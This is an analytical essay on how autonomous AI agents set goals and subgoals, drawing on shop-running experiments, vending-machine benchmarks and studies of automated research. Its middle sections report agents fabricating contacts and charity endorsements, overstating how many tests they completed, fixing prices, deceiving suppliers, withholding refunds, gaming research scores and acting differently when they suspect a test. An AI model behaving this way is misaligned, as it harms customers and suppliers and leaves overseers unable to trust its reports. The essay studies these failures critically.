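| "Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can for it" (April) | Raise money for Helen Keller International and Malaria Consortium, on Twitter and by direct appeals | $1,984 |
| "Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person" (May) | Write interactive science fiction and perform it in a San Francisco park | 23 people came |
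| "Create your own merch store. Whichever agent's store makes the most profit wins!" (June) | Publish large numbers of promotional articles, or cut prices | About $200 in sales |
| "Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment" (September) | Test how an AI's personality affects people's trust in it | 39 of the 126 participants they needed |
| "Reduce global poverty as much as you can" (October) | Build a website that checks which benefits a person can claim, and email charities about it | A working website that no charity adopted |

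The study failed as an experiment because the agents never built in the conditions they meant to compare and had no control group. But they did recruit 39 strangers, which was an achievement given that they kept getting stuck on web forms.

People helped with some of this. Visitors could talk to the agents in the group chat while the agents raised the money and organised the event, and AI Digest closed the chat to outsiders midway through the merchandise goal. After that, staff mostly stepped in to set new goals or rescue stuck agents. They also stopped the agents from misleading the experiment's participants about payment and ethics approval. Tekofsky calls the later results almost fully autonomous, but adds that the audience and customers were often the Village's own viewers. An agent without that following would probably have sold less.

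The agents had more trouble staying with a goal than starting on one. OpenAI's o3 regularly left assigned goals to work on spreadsheets, and GPT-5 did the same, sometimes for weeks. While planning an event, o3 also reported a list of 93 contacts that didn't exist. The other agents treated it as real, and each lost more than eight hours as a result.

The clearest case came in July. AI Digest's *Design the AI Village benchmark for open-ended goal pursuit* takes its title from that month's mandate, which continued "and test yourselves on it!" Three of the agents drafted nearly identical frameworks with the same name. AI Digest's summary calls the drafts independent, but the agents shared a chat. For ten days they wrote task descriptions and scoring rules and tested almost nothing. Then an organiser wrote that he would love to see them actually doing things. Claude Opus 4 immediately began building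 small web programs, spending about 25 minutes on each. It eventually reported completing more than 50 tests, but Tekofsky says it had done only a fraction of them.

o3 noticed that a row had disappeared from the benchmark's score sheet. It spent nearly two weeks scrolling through old versions of the file to recover it, and was still scrolling when the goal ended. Trying to recover the score made sense for the first few minutes. After that, o3 could probably have repeated the test and entered a new row, and an agent trying to complete the benchmark would have done so.

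Newer models do better, according to Tekofsky. GPT-5.2 had not abandoned its goals for spreadsheets or invented a budget or a telephone, as o3 had. Claude Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 8. GPT-5.2 had been in the Village for only a few weeks, though, so its lack of such failures is weaker evidence than o3's failures. Tekofsky also observes that the late-2025 agents often became less effective once they had done the most obvious tasks. Under an open mandate, agents then need to think of something new to do.

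A more recent fundraiser, for Doctors Without Borders, had a similar problem. Kozobarich found that the agents put more effort into letting donors verify the payment links than into finding donors, in case nobody trusted a campaign run by AI. They also had fewer ways to find donors because their rules barred them from contacting strangers.

AI Digest had reason to restrict such messages. In autumn 2025, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to promote the benefits website and a puzzle game. Most of the emails contained made-up claims about partnerships or users, and only a few dozen reached a real address. One charity, Heifer International, sent a polite rejection that was probably automated. The agents recorded it in memory as "social proof" to mention in all future emails. Kozobarich reports that by the end they were telling people that Heifer used the website to check the eligibility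 of more than 100 million people. In December, under a mandate to perform acts of kindness, the agents sent thank-you emails to strangers, some of whom regarded the emails as spam.

It is hard to tell how much of this was deliberate. Tekofsky and her colleagues reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent stated that it would make something up and then did. Most of the false claims came without such a statement. The Heifer claim shows how a false claim can develop without one, since each version was only somewhat more exaggerated than the note before it.

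### Project Vend

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, let an agent run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Project Vend* quotes the mandate: "Your task is to generate profits from it by stocking it with popular products". Claudius could buy from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

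Claudius chose the stock, the prices and the suppliers. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others made similar requests, and Claudius started a line of "specialty metal items". It quoted prices for the cubes without finding out what they cost, and sold many of them at a loss. It also launched a service for ordering unusual products in advance, which an employee had suggested.

Claudius missed some much easier opportunities, and the shop lost money. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, and Claudius replied that it would bear the request in mind. It gave a 25 per cent discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

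Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also played the part of the wholesaler, which Claudius didn't know.

The later report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers a second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. Claudius now had customer records, a web browser and a display of what each item had cost. Anthropic had the business open branches in New York and London because employees there felt left out, so the expansion was not a subgoal that Claudius invented.

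Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, with a tool for setting Claudius targets. Seymour set a revenue target of $15,000 for the quarter, although the original mandate was to make a profit. It also banned margins below 50 per cent. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but Seymour tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item, while a discount cost only part of it. Seymour turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. The two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning on some nights.

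Loss-making weeks nevertheless became rare. Anthropic thinks this may have happened despite the chief executive, and gives much of the credit to procedures. Its new prompts made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a product request, a subgoal Claudius had failed to set for itself.

Some of the subgoals Claudius set were still poor. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer at $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage, and it had no authority to hire anyone. Claudius and Seymour also agreed to sell onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour cancelled the deal after another employee told them that a 1958 law forbids such contracts. These plans could have broken the law, but there is no sign that the agents knew this.

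People monitored the agents closely throughout. Claudius couldn't pay for anything itself, so a human saw every purchase. Andon Labs says in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that it monitored almost every customer interaction on its network of real machines by hand and had other AI agents check the rest of the output. But a human check doesn't guarantee good purchases. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters try to outwit the system, the shop there ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, according to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*.

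### Vending-Bench

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version, which Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) introduced as a test of whether agents can stay coherent over long periods. Each task was very simple, but performance often deteriorated during a run. The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, starts each agent with $500, runs for a simulated year and scores it only on its final bank balance. Radio Royal quotes the prompt as "Do whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance after one year of operation". In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another, trade and send money.

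Balances have risen quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 set a record in February 2026 with an average of about $8,000. By September GPT-6 Astra was averaging $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol at $14,428 and Claude Opus 5 at $11,182. These figures come from solo runs, so none of the money came from deals with rivals. (TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* attributes the Opus 5 figure to the competitive version.)

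The score doesn't show how an agent made its money. In a survey of such tests, which now include simulated online shops and a supermarket, *AutoVend* (2026) notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. Andon Labs has therefore also read what the agents wrote and found several subgoals that nobody had assigned.

Some of these subgoals came at customers' expense. Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided against it. In its review of the year, the agent listed "Refund Avoidance" among its successful strategies and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars, according to Claude World. These savings were a small part of its $8,000 balance, so the agent had made a policy of cheating customers for a fairly minor gain.

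Opus 4.6 got a 40 per cent price cut from a supplier by claiming to buy more than 500 units a month from it exclusively, though it had already ordered from the supplier's competitors. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) shows that newer models from several companies also deceive suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments from the suppliers that had sent them.

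In the Arena, agents also fixed prices. Opus 4.6 recruited all three competitors into a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also steered rivals towards expensive suppliers. Opus 4.8 raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent under a similar agreement, and threatened a price war against agents that broke it. Apart from the price-fixing, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the deception or power-seeking of the earlier Claude models.

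Claude Fable 5 returned to some of that behaviour. It planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model that proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, while GPT-5.5 never did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) also reports other business simulations, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With so few runs, a gap at least this wide would appear in about one comparison in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. The three models that Andon Labs tested in September 2026 didn't collude.

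Agents that know they are in a simulation may behave differently from agents that deal with real people. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment to customers because they were "part of the simulation anyway". But in one run it called price-fixing wrong "even in a simulation", then considered proposing it.

Suspecting a test can also make an agent timid. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, November 2026), a Chinese news item, described a run in which Claude Fable 5.2 suspected throughout that it was being tested and recalled details of the benchmark from the published paper. When a supplier went bankrupt, it assumed somebody had set a trap. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and came twelfth.

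### Missing subgoals and harmful ones

The agents failed in two ways that call for different remedies. Sometimes they didn't think of a useful subgoal or lost track of one, and sometimes they thought of one that worked but left someone else worse off.

| Case | Setting | Useful subgoal that was missing | Harmful subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village fundraisers | Real | Spend more of the time on reaching donors | None reported |
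| Village poverty goal | Real | Find people who would use the website | Win over charities with false claims |
| Project Vend, first phase | Real | Find out what an item costs before pricing it | None reported |
| Project Vend, second phase | Real | Check whether a deal is legal | Hire a guard below the minimum wage |
| Vending-Bench 2 and Arena | Simulated | Keep the machine full (Opus 4.8) | Fix prices, deceive suppliers, avoid refunds |

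The harmful subgoals in Vending-Bench were mostly effective ways to make money. Lying about exclusivity lowered the price, so an agent pursuing only a larger balance had good reason to try it. Claudius's generosity, by contrast, lost money, and Claudius returned to it even after agreeing that it made no sense. Pleasing customers therefore looks more like an added aim than a means to profit. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful led it to do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

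The wording of the mandates explains few of the missing subgoals. "Generate profits" and "raise as much money as you can" both make clear what to increase, yet the agents gave away stock and wrote coordination documents. The wording may have contributed a little in two cases. The benchmark goal began with the word "design", which perhaps encouraged a long design phase, and Claudius's prompt mentioned popular products, and the tungsten cubes were popular. People later supplied two of the missing subgoals through more specific instructions. The organiser's message got Opus 4 to start testing, and the new procedures got Claudius to check prices.

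Opus 4.8 also did badly under Vending-Bench's very explicit prompt. It often left its vending machine mostly empty, sent more than $9,000 to a fraudulent supplier in one run, and rewrote the same strategy note about 100 times per run. Andon Labs' main hypothesis is that the model's long reasoning forced it to compress its memory more often, which made it forget more. It performed much better on the same mandate with a lower reasoning setting.

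The instruction to "do whatever it takes" is a more plausible explanation for harmful subgoals. It comes close to telling the agent to ignore other people's interests, and the scoring doesn't penalise an agent for cheating them. Yet models that ran the same business for the same score behaved very differently. Opus 4.6 organised a cartel, while GPT-5.5 refused to join one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 turned down collusion because "ethics and integrity matter more", but when Opus 4.8 declined, it seemed to do so mainly to avoid a penalty. The prompt can't account for these differences, so much of the explanation must lie in the models.

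Agents can also deceive without such a prompt. The agents that invented partnerships with charities had only been told to reduce poverty as much as they could. Most people would consider that instruction entirely benign, although it does set a goal of doing the maximum, and the agents may have seen false claims as a way to get more replies.

The difference in behaviour between Project Vend and Vending-Bench can't be attributed to the wording of the prompts alone. In Project Vend, a Claude model told to "generate profits" gave things away, while in Vending-Bench another told to do "whatever it takes" withheld refunds. But Project Vend's customers were Anthropic employees asking for favours, Vending-Bench's were simulated strangers, and the models were about a year apart. Measuring the effect of the wording would require running the same model in the same shop with only the prompt changed.

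The results suggest that an agent can do well without a cartel. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games in September 2026 and, like its two opponents, didn't collude. But it kept goods it hadn't paid for, so its record isn't evidence that an agent can be honest with suppliers without doing worse.

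## Research mandates and the choice of question

A business mandate at least names something to increase. "Run this research project on sleep and memory" doesn't, so the agent has more to settle before it can tell whether it is making progress. It helps to list the decisions separately, because different people or systems can make each one:

- the field (sleep and memory, rather than diet and memory)
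- the question (do students who sleep longer remember more?)
- the hypothesis (extra sleep helps, but only up to about eight hours)
- the method (compare each student's long and short nights)
- what counts as an answer (how many more words, and how sure one has to be)
- when to stop

In the university example, people chose the field and let the agent decide everything else. Most organisations that now run research agents make more of the decisions themselves.

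### Goals with a score attached

Anthropic's evidence for its career ladder, from specified tasks up to deciding which problems matter, gets thinner towards the top.

To test models on work with a specified goal, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version that still passes the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, so the comparison between models is more informative than any single figure.

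Anthropic reports that in May 2026 Claude succeeded on 76 per cent of the open-ended problems engineers gave it, as judged by another Claude, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asked a group of agents to research whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, though their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric.

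*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, divided the work in the same way. People picked ten faults in language models, such as sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), and chose benchmarks for each. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then proposed training methods and tested them. For comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

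Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. If the scores of 150 methods differed only by random noise, the best score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average.

Thirty runs started from a researcher's idea, and in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. The two sets did about equally well, which suggests that a human hint about method adds little. The comparison can't show that people could stop choosing which faults to fix, because every run had an assigned fault and assigned benchmarks.

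The agents were free to choose their methods, but their choices varied less than one might expect. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods used the same basic approach, taken from the best-known earlier work. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that a model judged novel, the winning method did much better on power-seeking in a separate behavioural audit and worse on sycophancy. A few agents also sought higher scores in ways that did not help answer the research question. Of 1,601 methods, 39 involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result.

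The only evidence Anthropic offers about judgement concerns smaller choices than which problems matter. It found 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A Claude that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64 per cent of cases, up from 51 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Anthropic had picked those moments because the person had chosen badly. On 127 others, where the person's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If f is the share of a researcher's decisions that are poor, a model with these two rates would win at least half of all comparisons only when

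0.64f + 0.20(1 − f) ≥ 0.50, or f ≥ 0.68.

A researcher would have to choose badly about two times in three. And in all these sessions somebody had already decided what to investigate.

Anthropic acknowledges large gaps in how Claude chooses goals but argues that they may matter less than they seem to. It says most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That could well be true of the speed of progress, but somebody still has to choose what to scale up.

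### When nobody supplies a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents real research questions without a benchmark score to improve. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The researchers who wrote those papers worded the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper, plus computing credits.

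One question was whether a language model's personality can be broken down, measured and controlled as a position in a "trait space" by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a certain kind of model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes "materially worse" on new data.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

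The agents' opening hypotheses were sensible, and the researchers recognised some of their own early ideas in them. The agents did worse when they had to use experiments to choose between the hypotheses. The agent working on personality had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The agent working on the detector considered six approaches and rejected them all after weak tests on artificially altered data. This took it less than 14 hours, and it had 110 left. It then changed the question and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

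Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up may have encouraged this, because it required a paper and didn't let the agent report that it had failed. The agent in effect kept the subgoal of finishing a paper and gave up the detector the paper was supposed to be about.

Some of the worst faults were in the definitions. The agent studying personality had to decide which traits to study and how to measure them. David Africa, a reviewer, thought it had hand-picked its five main traits and used a "weak and potentially circular" measure. An AI reviewer within the agent's set-up asked how a fixed list of words could measure wordiness rather than topic. The agent decided what "trait" would mean in experiments on a question people had written, much as the university's agent decided that "sleep" meant hours slept.

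The agents were also bad at judging when to stop. Their internal reviewer never recommended acceptance, and they mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget, and one declared the work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. A rerun of the detector question with GPT-5.6 Sol instead spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It did find real data to test on, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution.

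Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers may have been biased. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had spent months on their own answer to the same question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The internal reviewer's rejections make it less likely that human prejudice explains the scores, but because both papers were weak, it is unclear whether that reviewer would have accepted a good one.

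### Systems that pick their own ideas

*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI and several universities that chooses its own research question. A user names a subfield of machine learning, and the system builds an archive of ideas, each with a reason for pursuing it and a plan for testing it. It searches the literature and discards ideas that look too similar to published work. Then it runs the experiments and writes the paper.

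For its main test, the team gave the system the theme of a conference workshop on the limitations of deep learning and submitted three of the resulting papers to the workshop with the organisers' consent. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. They gave one of the three papers an average score of 6.33, which was above the acceptance threshold, but the team withdrew it as planned. The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference, and the team judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference. The study later appeared in *Nature*, according to the reference list of *AI for Auto-Research* (2026).

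In this test, people chose the theme and also selected the most promising outputs at every stage, partly by whether an idea suited the workshop. Yamada and colleagues rightly point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, along with others and at greater cost. But someone would then have had to pick those three from the rest.

The system's own novelty check is unreliable. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (2026) tested ten novelty checks on machine-generated ideas that human annotators had compared with existing papers. The check in the second version of the AI Scientist rejected 14 of the 28 ideas that the annotators considered new and 10 of the 17 that they considered already done, so it was nearly as likely to reject a new idea as an old one. Each idea had one annotator, and the sample deliberately included hard cases, so the check may do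 better on ordinary ideas. Still, some of the system's apparent preference for certain questions is probably due to which ideas the check happened to let through.

A much larger experiment ended in November 2026. According to the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories spent twelve weeks on alphaXiv, a platform for sharing research papers, and produced 936 studies. People set the general directions and the budgets, while the agents formed hypotheses and designed experiments. They often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with recent human papers, without knowing which were which, and gave these average scores out of 10:

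| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

AI judges may favour the way AI systems write, which would generally inflate the agents' scores. That bias wouldn't easily explain why the agents scored much higher on rigour but lower on novelty and significance, the two criteria that depend most on the choice of question.

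### Ideas before and after execution

Judging an idea before anyone has tried it is hard even for experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea, written either by an expert or by a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They spent about 100 hours each on carrying the ideas out, and could adjust details such as the dataset but not the core method. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from scored the results from 1 to 10. These are the averages, with scores from an earlier review of the bare ideas:

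| Criterion | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on every criterion. The model's ideas ended up slightly lower, but with 43 projects that final difference could easily be chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is also several generations old, so the size of the drop may not apply to newer models. The lesson more likely to hold is that a proposal can impress reviewers without being worth working on, which is a problem for anyone who approves an agent's research question by reading a list of proposals.

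In *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (November 2026), Si, Chu and colleagues instead measured how closely an agent's decisions match those of researchers who had similar information. They took 152 papers selected for talks at ICLR, another leading AI conference. They gave Claude Code the works each paper built on and a general research direction, and asked for an idea. Ideas were scored against a checklist drawn from the real paper, with 1 for each element present, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for a miss. The best idea for each paper scored 0.29 on average. The agent scored 0.36 when given the paper's idea and asked to plan the experiments, and 0.65 when given the findings and asked to write the paper.

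The agent's best attempts at an idea fully matched 42 per cent of the checklist items about the research problem, but only 12 per cent of those about the method. The prompt had already supplied part of the problem, while the method was almost entirely up to the agent. A mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake, because two groups of researchers starting from the same papers would also choose different methods. However, an AI classifier labelled 78.4 per cent of the agent's ideas as mainly combining elements of the papers it had been given. In a sample of 20 that Si, Chu and colleagues checked by hand, 17 of the agent's ideas did this and none of the corresponding human ideas did. The researchers ran the agent on Claude Sonnet 4.5 because its training data ended before the papers appeared, and newer models may have different habits.

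### Priorities at OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale or pause a system. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text.

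That last figure is weak evidence about who decides. The two-word mandate "Grow revenue" can determine months of work, and a one-line suggestion about what to train next would barely change a count of text.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, according to OpenAI's November update, the share of such tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Part of the rise may come from staff changing which tasks they gave the agents. A Russian report on the same update, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds the researchers' views on who came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those working on safety and the later stages of training credited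 people with all the main ideas. Some who worked on the initial training had developed ideas together with Codex, and one said that the agent had suggested important ones.

Researchers have an obvious interest in crediting researchers. But one researcher thought he was still the better judge of which ideas deserved attention, and wasn't at all sure he would remain so.

### Who decided what

This is how the projects divided the decisions, with a dash where the source gives no answer:

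| Project | Field | Question | Hypothesis and method | What counts as an answer | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's supervision problem | People | People | Agents | People | – |
| Chen and colleagues | People | People | Agents | People | A fixed rule |
| Kirgis and colleagues | People | People | Agents | Agents, then human reviewers | Agents, before a deadline |
| AI Scientist | People | System, with human filtering | System | System, then human reviewers | – |
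| alphaXiv | People | Agents | Agents | Agents, then people | – |
| OpenAI's research intern | People | People | Mostly people | People | People |

No project let the agents choose the field, so they had less say in setting priorities than in any other part of the research. This mainly reflects what people have delegated. It doesn't show what agents would choose if nobody named a field, though the familiar topics on alphaXiv suggest that their choices might be conventional.

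The evidence that agents could not yet set priorities well is less solid, because much of it comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic itself reported the speed-ups, success rates, 97 per cent result and next-step test for its agents, and later the R&D Automation Index. OpenAI itself reported its agents' completion rates, the breakdown of their output and its researchers' opinions. Both companies have reasons to present their agents as capable and their staff as in charge. The independent studies don't test priorities directly either, but they find the same weakness in judging what is worth pursuing.

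Agents contribute most to the method and the working definitions. Much of what they choose here is also conventional, as the 98 per cent agreement on sycophancy shows, but neither the principal nor the question had specified it. These choices can also change the question without anyone noticing. The researchers who wanted an alarm for "materially worse" accuracy had defined their problem in some detail, but the agent still had to decide how large a loss was material.

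## Measuring the agent's share by attributing decisions

In the research projects, people and agents often both had a hand in the same decision, such as what counted as "materially worse" accuracy. One way to put a number on the agent's share is to list the decisions in a piece of work, record who made each of them and calculate

agent's share = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of decision i and aᵢ is the credit the agent gets for it, from 0 to 1. Before the result means anything, somebody has to choose the unit to count, the weights, and a rule for decisions that one party proposes and the other accepts.

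### Ten decisions at the shop

Suppose the shop owner sits down with her agent for an afternoon instead of leaving it to work alone. She tells it to win back lapsed customers without offering a discount. The agent suggests three other offers, she picks free postage, and the agent writes and schedules an email. Someone who reads the log afterwards might list ten decisions:

| Decision | Who made it | Weight |
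|---|---|---|
| Work on lapsed customers | Owner | 9 |
| Offer no discount | Owner | 4 |
| Offer free postage | Agent proposed, owner chose | 3 |
| Send an email rather than a letter | Agent | 4 |
| Count customers as lapsed after six months | Agent | 1 |
| Judge the result by orders after 30 days | Agent | 1 |
| Name the offer in the subject line | Agent | 1 |
| Put a picture of a parcel at the top | Agent | 1 |
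| Send it on Tuesday morning | Agent | 1 |
| Leave out customers with an open complaint | Agent | 1 |

Each decision gets a weight of 1, plus 1 for every other decision on the list that someone would have had to make again if it had gone the other way. If the owner had chosen to look for new customers, for example, only the ban on discounts would have survived. These are the agent's shares:

| Scoring | Free postage credited to the owner | Free postage credited to the agent |
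|---|---|---|
| By count | 7/10 = 70% | 8/10 = 80% |
| By weight | 10/26 = 38% | 13/26 = 50% |

An owner can use the count to see how often the agent relied on its own judgement. The weighted figure is better for understanding why the shop spent the afternoon on lapsed customers.

The agent's share depends as much on how decisions are divided as on how they are weighted. Suppose the reader of the log lists an email's subject line, greeting, three paragraphs and sign-off as separate decisions. One decision becomes six, and the agent's share by count rises from 70 to 80 per cent, although the email is the same. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, had a similar problem when it divided AI research into tasks in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Its rule was to split a task if AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. A reasonable equivalent here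 is to split a decision only if the owner could easily have made one part and the agent another.

Weights in euros don't work for specifications. If the agent had decided that only recurring revenue counts, the value of that decision in euros would depend on whether one-off orders count, which is what the decision settled. Counting dependent decisions instead can underrate a decision whose effects come later. The decision to judge the result by orders after 30 days gets a weight of only 1 because nothing else that afternoon depended on it, yet it may determine what the agent does for the rest of the year.

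The free postage example shows why we need a rule for dividing credit when an agent makes proposals. The owner made a real choice between three offers, but the agent decided which three she saw, so splitting the credit equally would be a fair compromise. If the agent had made a single suggestion and she had clicked "approve" without reading it, the agent should get most of the credit. Proposals are common. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stops, it is most often to offer the user a choice between approaches.

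### Attribution in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) applies this kind of attribution to about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, which about 235,000 people ran between October 2025 and April 2026. All the sessions were interactive, so a person typed a prompt, Claude worked on it, and the person then typed another. The attribution worked as follows:

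1. A language model acting as a classifier read the session and listed its meaningful decisions.
2. It separated planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) from execution decisions (such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).
3. It attributed each decision to either the user or Claude.
4. This gave every session two numbers, the user's share of the planning decisions and the user's share of the execution decisions.

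On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions. Anthropic summarises this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it. But Claude made about 30 per cent of the planning decisions even with a person at the keyboard. That 30 per cent includes both means and specifications, because planning covers choosing an approach and choosing what counts as done. In the shop session, the first six decisions in the table would probably count as planning. The owner made two or three of them, so she did less of the planning than the average Claude Code user.

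The study also measured how much Claude did between prompts. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions after each prompt, such as reading a file or running a command. It took about 16 actions per turn in sessions where it made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions, and about eight in sessions where the user made over 80 per cent of the execution decisions.

The number of actions is a poor measure of the agent's share. Prompts from users the classifier rated as novices led to about five actions, while experts' prompts led to about twelve. One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but tells Claude exactly which rules an account-reconciliation script must enforce. Her prompt could lead to many actions even though nearly all the goal content is hers.

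The averages also weight every session equally, regardless of how many decisions it contained. Suppose one session has two planning decisions and the user makes both, while another has 40 and the user makes ten. The user's average share is (100 + 25)/2 = 62.5 per cent, but the user made only 12 of the 42 decisions, or 29 per cent. Within a session, the classifier appears to count large and small decisions equally. If users tend to make the large ones, the 70 per cent figure understates their influence on the plan.

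Nobody knows exactly how accurate the attributions are. Anthropic compared some of its classifications with data that its software records automatically, and over 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. These records can show that code changed, but not whose idea the change was. Anthropic also says the classifiers agree with a stronger reference model on a majority of sessions. This is fairly weak evidence of accuracy, because a majority could be little more than half and both models can make the same mistake. Anthropic says sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as the correct answer.

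Another problem is that the classifier has to credit either Claude or the user with goal content that comes from the environment or the standing instructions. About a quarter of the sessions consisted mainly of fixing something broken. If a failing test points to one faulty line, neither Claude nor the user has much choice about what to do next.

### Why the figures don't apply to unattended agents

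The study can't show that an agent told to "grow revenue" would make the same share of planning decisions, about 30 per cent, because it left out non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. People probably also choose interactive sessions for work they want to steer.

The same agent with the same instruction would get a different score if the user were absent. Suppose a session contains ten planning decisions and the user makes seven, three of them by answering Claude's questions. If Claude works overnight without the user, it has to settle those three questions itself, and the user's share falls from 70 to 40 per cent even though Claude's habits and abilities haven't changed.

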